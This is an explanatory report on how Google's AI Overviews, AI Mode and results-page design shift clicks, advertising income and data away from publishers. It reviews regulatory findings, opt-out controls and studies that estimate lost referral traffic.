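# Search Platforms and Publishers: How Results-Page Design Shifts Value, and What Can Be Done About It

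## How search engines and publishers came to depend on each other

A search engine finds web pages that match what a user types and lists links to them on a results page, alongside advertisements and other boxes. Google Search, owned by Alphabet, is by far the largest. The web pages come from publishers, which include newspapers and magazines but also Wikipedia, forums and small hobby sites. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), uses this broad definition in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a set of binding rules on Google's use of web content. For about two decades, publishers provided content to search engines in exchange for readers. Since 2024, Google has placed AI-generated answers that draw on publishers' pages at the top of many results pages, and the two sides now dispute whether the exchange still holds.

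### Content in return for readers

As websites multiplied, users needed search engines to find what they wanted. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, a forthcoming law review article by Singh and Scott Morton, a legal scholar and an economist at Yale, describes the resulting arrangement as broadly symbiotic. Publishers let search engines copy their pages. The search engines used the copies to decide which pages to list, and the links sent readers back to the publishers. Most publishers never signed a contract or received a fee, and allowed the copying by not blocking it.

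A referral is a visit to a website through a link on another service, and publishers earn income from referrals in several ways. Readers see advertisements, and some subscribe after reaching the limit on free articles. Others sign up for a newsletter or get used to typing the site's address, after which the publisher no longer needs the search engine to reach them. Singh and Scott Morton distinguish investment in a brand, which leads people to look for a publisher by name, from reliance on referrals. Brand investment also relies partly on search, because people type "Financial Times" into Google and click the result. Searching for a site by name is so common that "Google.com" is among the most frequent queries on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, according to the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025).

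Google got the content for its search engine without paying for it, and good results drew users whose attention it could sell to advertisers. Singh and Scott Morton see a tension in this from the start, because Google gains from keeping users on the results page while publishers need them to click through to their sites.

Publishers depend heavily on search engines for traffic. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites industry reports that 70 to 80 percent of Wikipedia's traffic comes from organic results, the unpaid links that a search engine ranks by relevance. For news, the CMA found that the News tab and Top Stories box in Google Search, together with Google's article feed Discover, account for the vast majority of referral traffic to publishers.

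Evidence also suggests that publishers gained from the older kind of listing. Liu (2026) recounts in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that news sites lost visits when Google News dropped one publisher's content, when it closed in Spain, and when it stopped showing extracts from German publishers that withheld consent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report that when Associated Press content disappeared from Google News, traffic fell at other publishers too, so the service had been leading readers to sites beyond the one they first clicked. These studies concern only visits, and a publisher that gains readers from a listing can still have reason to ask for better terms.

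### What happens to a page

Suppose a newspaper publishes a guide to renewing a passport. Google can find it using Googlebot, a crawler that follows links across the web and copies the pages it reaches. Before crawling a site, Googlebot checks robots.txt, a text file in which the publisher lists the parts crawlers should not visit. Google then indexes the page by processing the copy and storing it in a database of what each page contains. A publisher can keep a page out of this index with a "noindex" tag.

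When somebody then searches for "renew passport", Google finds the matching pages in its index and ranks them. The guide appears as a title, a link and a snippet, which is a line or two of text that helps the user judge whether the page is worth opening. The publisher can remove or shorten the snippet with two further tags, "nosnippet" and "max-snippet" respectively.

Generative AI has added two more uses, training and fine-tuning. Training sets a model's internal parameters using huge quantities of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them further using a smaller, chosen set. Both happen before anyone asks a question. The passport guide becomes one of many texts that shape the model, and the process leads few readers, if any, back to the newspaper.

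In grounding, Google retrieves relevant pages at the moment of the query, and a model writes an answer from them. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a custom version of Gemini, Google's AI model, works with the ordinary ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts, and the answer links to supporting pages. Grounding can put the current passport fee from the guide straight into the answer, which may remove the reason to visit the publisher's site, but unlike training, it also offers a link.

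Before 2026, publishers could refuse some of these uses separately but not others. Liu describes the controls and their drawbacks, which the table below lists by use.

| Use of the page | How a publisher could refuse | Consequence in ordinary Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling, indexing and ranking | Block Googlebot in robots.txt, or add "noindex" | The page leaves Search, or stays listed with no description |
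| Snippet | Add "nosnippet" or "max-snippet" | The listing loses text and attracts fewer clicks |
| Training of Gemini models | Block Google-Extended in robots.txt (from September 2023) | None |
| Grounding of answers in Search | No separate control; only the first two methods worked | The same losses as in the first two rows |

Publishers could keep their pages out of grounding by removing their snippets, but they risked losing much of their traffic. Liu, citing the CMA, reports that news publishers' traffic fell by 45 percent when Google tested a similarly bare listing in 2019. Only 0.2 percent of the listings in Liu's own data lack a snippet. Blocking Google-Extended had no such drawback, but it did not keep sites out of AI Overviews. Before the change in 2026, sites that blocked it still appeared as sources on 40 percent of the AI Overviews for which they ranked in the top ten, compared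 with 47 percent for sites that blocked no AI crawlers.

Singh and Scott Morton write that Google denied publishers any way to opt out of AI uses without losing search visibility. That was accurate for grounding in Search until 2026, but it is too broad for training, given the Google-Extended control. The trade outlet PPC Land reported that this control did not cover fine-tuning until the CMA's rules added it. The complaint is therefore stronger on grounding. Google gave sites a place in Search only if they also supplied content for its generated answers, which economists call a tie. Liu gives the ordinary business reason that one index serves both products and a single condition spares Google from negotiating with millions of sites. In 2026, after the CMA's order, Google added a setting that lets sites appear in Search without supplying content for generated answers.

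### AI Overviews and AI Mode

An AI Overview is a generated answer that appears on the results page without the user requesting it. It is usually a few paragraphs long and links to some of its sources. Google made AI Overviews a default part of search in the United States in May 2024 and had extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025. By June 2026, Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of the feature, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

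AI Mode is a separate, conversational form of Google Search that replaces the list of links with a generated answer and lets users ask follow-up questions. Google says the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional one.

Estimates of how often AI Overviews appear vary by source and by the searches measured. The analytics firm Similarweb found them on about 43 percent of US searches in mid-2026, up from about 15 percent a year earlier. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported in July that Semrush, a competitor of Similarweb, put the share at about 48 percent. Xu and colleagues found a much lower share, 13.7 percent, among 55,393 queries from Google's public lists of trending searches. They ran each query in a fresh browser in the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 64.7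 percent of the queries worded as questions and 9.5 percent of the others.

The sample probably explains part of the gap, because trending searches tend to concern news events and Google withholds AI Overviews from rapidly evolving topics. A national average is a weak guide to any one publisher's exposure. A health site whose readers arrive with questions faces a rate closer to the 64.7 percent, while a sports desk may see few AI Overviews on match-day queries.

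Even searches for a publisher's own name may now often show AI Overviews. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that around 27 percent of brand-name searches had an AI Overview for most of that month, rising to 90.5 percent on September 27 and staying above 80 percent afterwards. These figures come from one vendor's keyword list over a short period, and the list is not limited to publishers. If the change lasts, though, it affects the readers whom publishers had worked hardest to win directly.

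Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), which draws on data up to about May, reports that use of AI Mode had levelled off and begun to soften after fast early growth. Goodwin's *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (2026) reports that by October AI Mode accounted for 6.8 percent of searches in Similarweb's dataset, and that the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. AI Overviews, which users see without choosing to, appear to be leading people to choose AI Mode.

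### Google as a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a platform that one group has to go through to reach another, and which can therefore set the terms of access. A large market share helps, but the test is whether the businesses on one side have another practical way to reach the people on the other. The European Union's Digital Markets Act makes "gatekeeper" a legal category and imposes the same duties on every firm in it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya contrasts this with Britain's approach, which sets separate rules for each firm.

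The two main conditions for "strategic market status" in the UK are substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. In October 2025 the CMA decided that Google met both in general search, which it described as a "key gateway" between people and the web. Google handled more than 90 percent of general search queries in the UK, a count that includes queries to AI assistants that draw on search results. Bing had less than 5 percent, and no traditional rival had gained materially on Google for at least fifteen years.

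The CMA gave several reasons why this position lasts. Google pays for or otherwise secures prominent distribution, it has more data than its rivals, and its scale in search advertising funds further investment. Its Android operating system and Chrome browser also influence where people begin a search. The CMA found that the use of AI assistants for general search was still comparatively low, although ChatGPT received more than a billion queries in the UK in June 2025, and it acknowledged that this could change. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not, for now, Google's Gemini assistant. It lasts five years and involves no finding of wrongdoing.

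The American finding does concern wrongdoing. In August 2024, in *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised general search, where its share had exceeded 80 percent since at least 2009. Singh and Scott Morton build on the ruling to argue that Google is also a monopsonist, a buyer with market power, because publishers have nowhere else to exchange their pages for comparable traffic. Their argument is plausible, but the court's monopoly finding concerned Google as a supplier of search, so whether Google has used the same power against publishers needs separate proof.

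### What counts as value

Here, a design "shifts value" when it moves clicks, advertising income, user data or control over the reader between search platforms and publishers.

Two randomised experiments that Liu cites found that an AI Overview cuts clicks to websites by about 40 percent on the searches where it appears. However, Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* describes total organic clicks to websites as relatively stable from one year to the next. Both can be true, since total searches may grow while each search yields fewer visits. A stable total can also hide large losses for particular publishers.

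Advertising income depends on where readers spend their attention. A reader who gets the passport fee from the results page sees no advertisement on the newspaper's site but may see one on Google's. Alphabet's revenue from "Google Search and other" was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 percent more than a year before, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That growth could reflect a shift of income from publishers, but Google would also earn more if people searched more.

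User data is the record of what people ask, what they open and what they ask next. A publisher learns from visits which articles hold readers and which lead to subscriptions. When people stop reading at the results page, Google keeps the record and the publisher gets at most a summary. Long AI Mode conversations probably widen this gap in knowledge, since they reveal more about a user's purpose than a two-word query does.

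Control over the reader is harder to measure. It covers who chooses the sources, who words the answer, and who can reach the same person again without paying an intermediary. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 29.8 percent of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear among the first-page results for the same query, so a publisher that ranks high cannot count on being cited. They also split the answers into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of them. This means a publisher can be cited for a statement it never made, though some of those failures reflect text that the researchers' software could not retrieve.

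These four do not always rise and fall together. If a publisher loses many visits from people who wanted one fact but few from likely subscribers, the fall in clicks overstates the fall in income. It can also understate it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also allow that publishers could gain, if better answers make searching easier and bring them more valuable visits.

An analyst first identifies the design choices that keep readers on the results page, then measures the visits publishers lose, estimates the money involved, and compares what each side could do without a deal. It makes sense to choose a legal basis for intervention and weigh the remedies only after these steps. The remedies are a right to opt out, payment for content, and rules for the layout and links of the results page.

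## Finding the design choices that keep readers on the search page

A results page can reduce visits to a publisher in two ways. It can answer the query, so that the reader no longer needs the publisher's article, or it can push the publisher's link to a part of the page where fewer people look. Analysts should measure these effects separately, because moving a link back up the page may win back readers who never saw it but does little to win back readers who already have the answer.

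### The position model

The position model splits each click into two steps:

chance of a click = chance the user looks at a result × chance of clicking once seen

*On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) cites eye-tracking experiments in which users looked at the second result almost as often as the first but clicked it less than a third as often. Their attention dropped sharply after the sixth or seventh result, where they had to start scrolling. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) cites an estimate that Google's first result receives about 30 percent of all clicks and the first page about 90 percent. It adds that attention depends on a search engine's design. Attention and click rates measured on an older layout may therefore not apply to a page with an AI Overview at the top.

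An invented example shows how the model works. Three organic results appear on a page, and a user may click more than one.

| Result | Users who see it | Share of those who click | Clicks per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 40% | 0.36 |
| Second | 60% | 25% | 0.15 |
| Third | 40% | 20% | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 0.59 |

Google then places a generated answer above the three results. The answer satisfies 30 percent of users, who click nothing. The other 70 percent still want a website, but the links are now further down the page, so the chance of seeing each one falls by 15 percent, from 90 to 76.5 percent for the first result. Clicks per search fall from 0.59 to 0.59 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.35, a drop of about 40 percent.

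If the analyst applies the effect of satisfying the query first, clicks fall to 0.41. This effect then accounts for 0.18 of the 0.24 clicks lost, and displacement accounts for the other 0.06. Displacement accounts for 0.09 if the analyst applies it first, so it is best to report its share as a range of 0.06 to 0.09.

These totals are close to real ones. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from randomly chosen users. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, users made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible. The similarity does not confirm the invented 30 and 15 percent, because an answer that satisfied 40 percent of users and displaced nothing would also leave 0.35 clicks. To separate the two channels, the analyst needs scrolling or eye-tracking data in addition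 to click counts, or a test page with a box of the same height that doesn't answer the query.

### Taking an inventory of the page

Oliveira and Lopes (2023), in *The Evolution of Web Search User Interfaces*, collected 5,653 Google results pages, dated 2000 to 2020, from the Internet Archive. They wrote software that recognised each element from markers in the page's code and recorded its upper-left corner, width and height. An analyst can use the same method on a current page to measure how far down the first organic result starts and how much of the first screen Google's own material fills. Gleason, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Google the Gatekeeper*, cite a study of 15,000 trending searches on mobile, in which Google gave 41 percent of the first page to its own services and direct answers.

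The table below lists what to record for each design choice.

| Design choice | What to record | Likely effect on publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | Whether it is above the first organic result | More people read the answer and fewer see the links |
| Space it takes | Distance to the first organic result; organic results visible without scrolling | Fewer people see the links |
| Text before a link | Words a user can read before the first source link, with the answer collapsed and expanded | More people have what they need before a link appears |
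| Source links | How many are visible at once, their size, and the clicks needed to reach the rest | Fewer people notice or open the sources |
| Links to Google searches | Where each link in the answer leads | The click stays with Google |
| Invitation to AI Mode | Its place and wording, and what follows a click | The next question produces another generated answer |
| Advertisements | Their number, labels and place relative to the answer | Organic links move down and paid links compete with them |
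| Defaults | What appears without a request, and the steps to avoid it | The other effects reach more users |

The answer's position is the most important design choice, because Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, where more than 80 percent of them appeared.

How much text appears before a link can depend on the device. Xu and colleagues note that Google shortens long answers by default and adds a "Show more" button, which their software had to press to collect the full text. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), reports that in April 2025 Google highlighted up to three sources beside the answer on a desktop computer, with a "Show all" button for the rest. On a phone, it might show none until the user pressed "Show more". An inventory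 of desktop pages alone would therefore make the sources look more prominent than they are to many readers.

Counting citations is not enough either. Xu and colleagues found a median of eight sources per AI Overview, so the 2025 desktop layout would initially hide more than half of a typical answer's sources. Chapekis and colleagues tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that only about 1 percent of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. That figure excludes any clicks on sources after the first three. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), which compares Google with the Chinese search engine Baidu, recommends measuring the visible sources separately from the answer's text, since similar answers can display different websites prominently.

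Some links in an AI Overview lead to another Google search. Zyppy's *How AI Overviews Shift Traffic From Publishers to Google* describes a search asking whether Milwaukee, a maker of power tools, offers a lifetime warranty. The answer contained four links, including "Hand Tools" and "Warranty Process". None led to the company's official warranty page, and the searches they opened included a full page of battery advertisements. Zyppy is a search consultancy openly critical of Google. Its example covers only one query, but an analyst can estimate how common such links are by following every link in a sample of answers.

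Google has long linked to its own searches. In *From 10 Blue Links Pages to Feature-Full Search Engine Results Pages* (2023), Oliveira and Lopes found "related searches" at the foot of Google's pages from 2008, each opening a new results page. In an AI Overview, such links appear where a reader would expect sources.

In Xu and colleagues' sample, only 2.16 percent of pages with an AI Overview had a sponsored result, 0.51 percent had one above the answer, and none had one inside it. Most searches in the sample concerned sport or entertainment, and the researchers expect more advertisements on searches by people who want to buy something. A publisher of product reviews should therefore test its own queries.

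A publisher's own queries are also the safest guide to how often an AI answer appears, because the rate was 18 percent in the Pew study and about 97 percent in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 84.3 percent of questions beginning with "how" but 47.9 percent of those beginning with "who".

Google can also change the wording of a publisher's listing, which affects how likely users who see it are to click. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) describes a test in which Google replaced The Verge's headline "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told CJR that the small experiment aimed to match titles to queries and help people find relevant pages, and that it did not plan to roll the feature out. Another Google experiment, Web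 Guide, uses Gemini to rank results and adds a generated description to each.

### How the page changed from 2004 to 2024

Singh and Scott Morton see the search page's history as a series of steps by which Google took more value from publishers. Advertisements first appeared on the right-hand side, clearly separate from the results. In 2004 Google began letting advertisers bid on competitors' brand names, so the Wall Street Journal could buy the top of the page for the search "Financial Times". The Financial Times then had to bid on its own name to be sure of keeping readers who were already looking for it. Publishers that had already spent money on their brands now had to pay for visits they used to receive free.

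They date Google's OneBox, which placed answers at the top of the page and pushed organic results down, to 2006. That date is uncertain, because the Google post they cite for it is about searching a company's internal information. Google then added news previews and knowledge panels, boxes of facts about a person, place or thing, which followed its launch of the Knowledge Graph in 2012. Google had previously used publishers' material to help rank pages, and now it was also displaying that material.

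By 2013, in their account, advertisements looked much like organic links, apart from a small, light-grey "Ad" label. The archived pages support the general trend but not every detail. Oliveira and Lopes found that advertisements mostly kept a coloured background until 2014. Google then marked them with a yellow "Ad" tag, which turned green in 2016. By 2020, both advertisements and organic results showed the web address in grey above the title. Oliveira and Lopes also found that advertisements were more concentrated than organic results in the part of the page visible without scrolling.

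The archive contains only seven pages from 2011 and none from 2005 or 2007. Its first knowledge panel dates from 2014, two years after Google launched the Knowledge Graph. Google may therefore have introduced a feature before it first appears in the archive.

Over the same period, Google prominently displayed its own services, including Google Shopping, Google Flights and YouTube. Gleason and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which Edelman and Lai compared searches where small differences in wording determined whether the Google Flights box appeared. The box increased clicks on advertisements by 65 percent and reduced organic clicks by 55 percent.

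To estimate the effect of individual features, Gleason and colleagues analysed 477,485 results pages that 1,756 people saw in 2020. They matched pairs of very similar queries in which one results page had the feature at the top and the other had an ordinary link. Direct answers, such as dictionary definitions and sports scores, reduced the share of searches that led to a click by 12.1 percentage points. Featured snippets, which quote an answer from one website above its link, reduced it by 6.5 points. A box of local businesses at the top raised organic clicks to Google's own sites by 22.5 points and reduced organic clicks to other sites by 13.9 points.

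Knowledge panels had no detectable effect on clicks, which complicates Singh and Scott Morton's history. However, an average over all websites can hide a loss for the site that supplied the facts. Gleason and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which McMahon, Johnson and Hecht removed the direct answers and knowledge panels that drew on Wikipedia. The rate of visits to Wikipedia rose from 11.1 to 20.5 percent. Because both features were removed together, the experiment does not show the effect of the panels alone.

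Singh and Scott Morton argue that the launch of AI Overviews in 2024 began a second stage, in which Google became in effect a publisher that sells advertisements without paying for reporting or editing. An AI Overview combines several pages into one answer, while a featured snippet quotes one page. But many of the searches where AI Overviews appeared already had an answer box. In a footnote, they cite an industry analysis by Ethan Smith, who disputes claims that search traffic has collapsed and says Google had previously shown featured snippets in 80 percent of cases. If that is right, comparing a page with an AI Overview to a plain list of links would attribute to the AI Overview losses that began earlier.

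### The redesign of May 2026

In May 2026 Google announced what it called the biggest upgrade to its search box in more than 25 years. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes a box that expands to fit long questions, suggests ways to phrase them, and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs. Users can also type a follow-up question into an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode.

VentureBeat describes this as merging the two features into a single flow. According to TechRepublic's *Google Gives Search Its Biggest AI Overhaul in 25 Years*, Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, said the company wanted to remove the "friction" between them. That friction had also given users a moment to choose a link.

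Accounts differ on what happened to the ordinary results. TIME (2026) reported that Google would generate a custom page with a summary "instead of the classic list of blue links", while Google said users would continue to get "a range of results". TechRadar also reported Google's assurance that the new box would not bring only AI responses. A search consultant quoted by PPC Land observed that AI Mode had not become the default, but that follow-up questions took users into it. An inventory of design choices should therefore cover the second and third questions in a session as well as the first page.

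The new box may also increase the number of AI Overviews by encouraging longer questions. In Xu and colleagues' sample, AI Overviews appeared on 10 percent of one-word queries and 58.1 percent of queries with six or more words. The shape of the search box is therefore a design choice worth recording, even though changing it does not move any links.

The position model does not fit AI Mode well, because a generated answer has no ranked list of organic results below it. It fits even less well with the "information agents" that Google announced at the same time. These programs monitor the web in the background for changes a user cares about, such as new flats to rent, and send a summary. Google planned to offer them first to paying subscribers, starting that summer. For both products, an analyst has to record which sources the answer or summary links to and how often people open them.

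### Testing Google's reasons

Google gives several reasons for these designs. It says AI Overviews provide quick answers along with links for people who want to explore further, and that it shows them where they add something to the ordinary results. In *A new era for AI Search*, it also says that queries reached an all-time high in the previous quarter. In response to earlier lawsuits about its results pages, Google argued that people prefer pages with many features, pointing out that other search engines had copied them.

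Executives' remarks do not settle what the designs are for. Zyppy quotes two from Reid, who promised in May 2024 that Google would keep sending "valuable traffic to publishers and creators" and in March 2025 called such traffic "kind of a necessary evil". Evidence about users is more useful, and an analyst can look for it in several ways.

One test is to remove the feature and see whether users are worse off. When Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews, people reported no change in how easily they found information or how good the results were, and they made about as many searches. More than 95 percent said they had noticed no change or were unsure. This is evidence against a large benefit to users and against the claim that AI Overviews make people search more, at least within two weeks. But the participants were desktop users from a paid online panel, and a survey could easily miss a few seconds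 saved on each search. Google's record number of queries may come partly from AI Mode, where follow-up questions add to the total.

The analyst can also compare the feature with a version that keeps fewer readers on the page. For example, Google could show the same answer with its sources visible from the start, or in a shorter box that leaves the first organic result on screen. If users of the new version find what they need just as quickly and visit more websites, the original design keeps readers on the page without helping them. If they take longer or give up more often, some of the visits that websites lose under the original design result from a real improvement for users.

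A third check is to see where people go when the answer does not satisfy them. In an experiment by Luca and others, cited by Gleason and colleagues, people were 40 percent more likely to click on Google's box of local businesses when it included listings from Google's competitors. Google's version showed only its own listings and served people less well, which is strong evidence that it mainly kept them on Google.

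Time spent on the page is harder to interpret. In Gleason and colleagues' study, direct answers added about 11 seconds to a visit to the results page, but they may have saved the reader a longer visit to a website. Chapekis and colleagues found that people ended their browsing session after 26 percent of pages with an AI Overview and 16 percent of pages without one. Some had probably found their answer and others had given up, but browsing records do not show which. A better measure is how long people take to finish a set task, with a check on whether they got the right answer.

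A design can help users a little and harm publishers a lot. The tests above measure the size of each effect, but deciding whether the trade-off is acceptable takes judgement. Writing in ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen ask whether the gains in convenience are large enough to justify the shift in value.

### Searches that never led to a click

A zero-click search is one after which the user clicks no link. Many of these searches are not lost visits, since someone who wants the time in Tokyo or the spelling of a word may need only the results page. Researchers call it "good abandonment" when users get what they want without clicking or searching again. Gleason and colleagues cite a study in which people abandoned 22 percent of their queries and were satisfied in 38 percent of those cases, or about 8 percent of all queries. In the same study, 45 percent of abandoned searches ended because the person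 rephrased the query, so the visit may have come one search later.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 72 percent of searches that triggered an AI Overview ended without a click to an outside website when the Overview was visible, compared with 54 percent when it was hidden. The Overview therefore accounts for 18 of every 72 zero-click searches, and an analyst who attributed all 72 to the Overview would overstate its effect fourfold.

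Comparing pages that have a feature with pages that lack it can mislead in the same way. Google shows direct answers mostly on questions that rarely lead to a click anyway. Before Gleason and colleagues matched similar queries, direct answers appeared to reduce the share of searches with a click by 37 percentage points, about three times their final estimate.

The 54 percent is not a natural baseline either, because Agarwal and Sen hid only the AI Overview and left Google's other features in place. Some of those searches might have led to a website if the page had fewer of these features. To measure the effect of AI Overviews alone, an analyst should compare the same page with and without the AI Overview. To measure the effect of everything Google has added since 2004, the analyst should compare the page with a plain list of links, which will probably give a larger estimated loss.

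## Measuring how many visits publishers lose

A publisher loses a visit to an AI Overview when the user would have clicked the publisher's link had the answer not appeared. Each search happens only once, so researchers can't observe what that user would have done without the answer. They estimate it from a comparison, such as the publisher's past traffic, a similar query, a country without AI Overviews, or a group of users for whom they have hidden the answer. Published estimates of lost traffic range from 5 percent to more than 50 percent, and much of the variation comes from the choice of comparison.

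The lack of a good comparison has already affected a court case. In September 2025 Judge Mehta, who had ruled against Google in the search monopoly case, refused to make the company offer publishers an opt-out from its AI products. He noted that no publisher had testified and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". In *No Cure Without Evidence*, Radsch (2026) quotes the decision and argues that the evidence now exists. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, but the argument is largely right about clicks.

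### Traffic before and after the launch

The easiest way to measure lost visits is to compare a publisher's traffic with its own past traffic. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's organic search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025. Google made AI Overviews a default part of search in the United States only in May 2024, so about two of those three years had passed before the feature could have had much effect.

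Digiday's *AI platforms are driving more traffic* gives a shorter comparison. Similarweb's count of US visits from organic search fell about 22 percent, from more than 2.3 billion in July 2024 to 1.8 billion in June 2025. Both months come after the launch of AI Overviews, so the fall reflects their spread to more searches along with everything else that changed that year. July 2024 was also an unusually busy month for American political news.

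ChatGPT was one of the other changes. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) followed the desktop browsing of American households. When a household took up ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, but 20 to 30 weeks later they were about 39 percent below their earlier level. Households chose when to start, so ChatGPT may not have caused the whole fall. Still, a publisher sees the same drop in search traffic whether its readers have left Google or stop at the AI Overview.

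Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report that average monthly search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles fell 15.7 percent after May 2024, from 4,222 per article to 3,559. Visits to the German versions of the same articles fell 10.8 percent, although Google had not yet made AI Overviews a default in Germany. An analyst who looked only at the English edition would have overstated the effect of AI Overviews almost threefold.

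### Searches with and without an AI Overview

Many industry studies compare searches that show an AI Overview with searches from the same period that do not. This controls for changes over time, but the two groups still differ because Google tends to show AI Overviews, like direct answers, on searches where people would click less anyway.

Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse*, an analysis by a vendor of AI search tools, illustrates this for news-related searches. AI Overviews appeared on 59 percent of weather searches, 39 percent of searches for market prices, and 27 percent of searches for definitions and explanations. Publishers' click-through rates on these topics were already low, at 13, 22 and 18 percent respectively.

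Selection can also make click rates rise when users have not changed their behaviour. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that the click rate for informational searches without an AI Overview rose from 2.93 to 3.97 percent during 2025, but warns that this group is skewed towards people who were going to click anyway. As Google adds AI Overviews to queries that rarely led to a click, the average for the remaining queries goes up, which can widen the gap between searches with and without an AI Overview.

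A browsing panel improves on this by following the same people through their own searches. Chapekis and colleagues matched one month of browsing by their 900 American adults to the results pages for 68,879 different queries. The panel clicked on a search result in 15 percent of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8 percent of visits to pages with one, or 47 percent less often. The researchers allowed for each person's habits, the length of the query, whether it was a question, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. The odds of a click were still about half as high with an AI Overview, before small adjustments for the form of the query.

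These controls do not account for what a person wanted from a search. Two people may type equally long questions, one looking for a date and the other for something to read, and Google may treat them differently. Chapekis and colleagues therefore say they cannot make causal claims. Some coverage was less careful, such as Fortune (2025), which responded to Pew's first release of the results with "It's official: Google's AI Overviews are eating search."

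The panel data have two smaller weaknesses. Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages they classed as having an AI Overview may not have had one when the person searched. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike, which would understate the gap. The researchers also recorded only the next page a person opened, so they missed anyone who went back to the results and clicked again.

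The panel is more reliable for clicks on links inside the AI answer, because counting them needs no comparison group. As the previous section noted, people clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent, so cited sources received about one click in nine. Agarwal and Sen, writing in ProMarket, put citations at about 8 percent of all clicks in their own data. By either estimate, being cited replaces only a small part of the visits publishers lose.

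### Comparing countries and communities

Google released AI Overviews in different countries at different times, so researchers can compare countries with and without the feature, and neither publishers nor users chose the timing. Economists had earlier used the closure of Google News in Spain to make the same kind of comparison. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan applied the method to Wikipedia, whose articles often exist in several languages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes the number of visits each article receives from search engines.

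They treated the English edition as exposed to AI Overviews from May 2024, since about 40 percent of its traffic comes from the United States. The German and French editions served as the comparison, because most of their readers were in countries where AI Overviews did not become a default until 2025. The estimate, called a difference-in-differences, takes the change in English visits and removes the change in visits to the same articles in the other language:

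effect = (English after ÷ English before) ÷ (German after ÷ German before) − 1

With the averages given above, the change is 0.843 ÷ 0.892 − 1, or a fall of 5.45 percent. The comparison with French gives a fall of 4.82 percent. Given statistical uncertainty, the German figure could be between about 3 and 8 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

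The method assumes that the two editions would have moved in parallel if Google had never launched AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested this by pretending that the launch happened in March 2024, and they found no significant effect at that date. They also calculated that the result holds if the editions drifted apart for other reasons after the launch by up to 40 percent of the largest change seen beforehand for German, or 35 percent for French. This is reasonable support for a fall but leaves room for doubt, since a drift as large as the biggest earlier one would undo the result.

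The estimate also depends on which language edition is used for comparison. The fall was 16.53 percent when measured against the Japanese edition, over a period that ended before Google launched AI Overviews in Japan in August 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese audience is very different and the period was short. Other researchers still quote about 15 percent from an earlier version of the paper, so citations should use the October 27, 2026 version.

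*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of referrals. The measure is limited because it combines Google with other search engines, does not record readers' countries, and counts only the page where a reader arrives. Wikipedia gets about 40 percent of its traffic from readers who follow links between articles, so it may lose further page views with each lost arrival.

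Reddit, the discussion site, appears to have gained from AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares daily activity in 105,012 Reddit communities between January 2024 and July 2025. Google can cite general communities in AI Overviews, but its policy on sexually explicit material excludes adult communities, which still appear in ordinary results. After Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, comments rose by 12.0 percent and the number of people commenting by 12.4 percent in the general communities, relative to the adult ones.

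Their explanation is that an AI Overview can replace a fact but not a discussion. A user who asks for the capital of France needs only the answer, but a user who asks what it is like to live in Paris may want to read what residents have written. To test this, they used a language model to classify the communities as fact-based or experience-based. The effect on comments was 2.3 times as large in the experience-based communities. After Google introduced AI Mode, which allows follow-up questions, this advantage disappeared for comments and shrank by 59 percent for the number of commenters.

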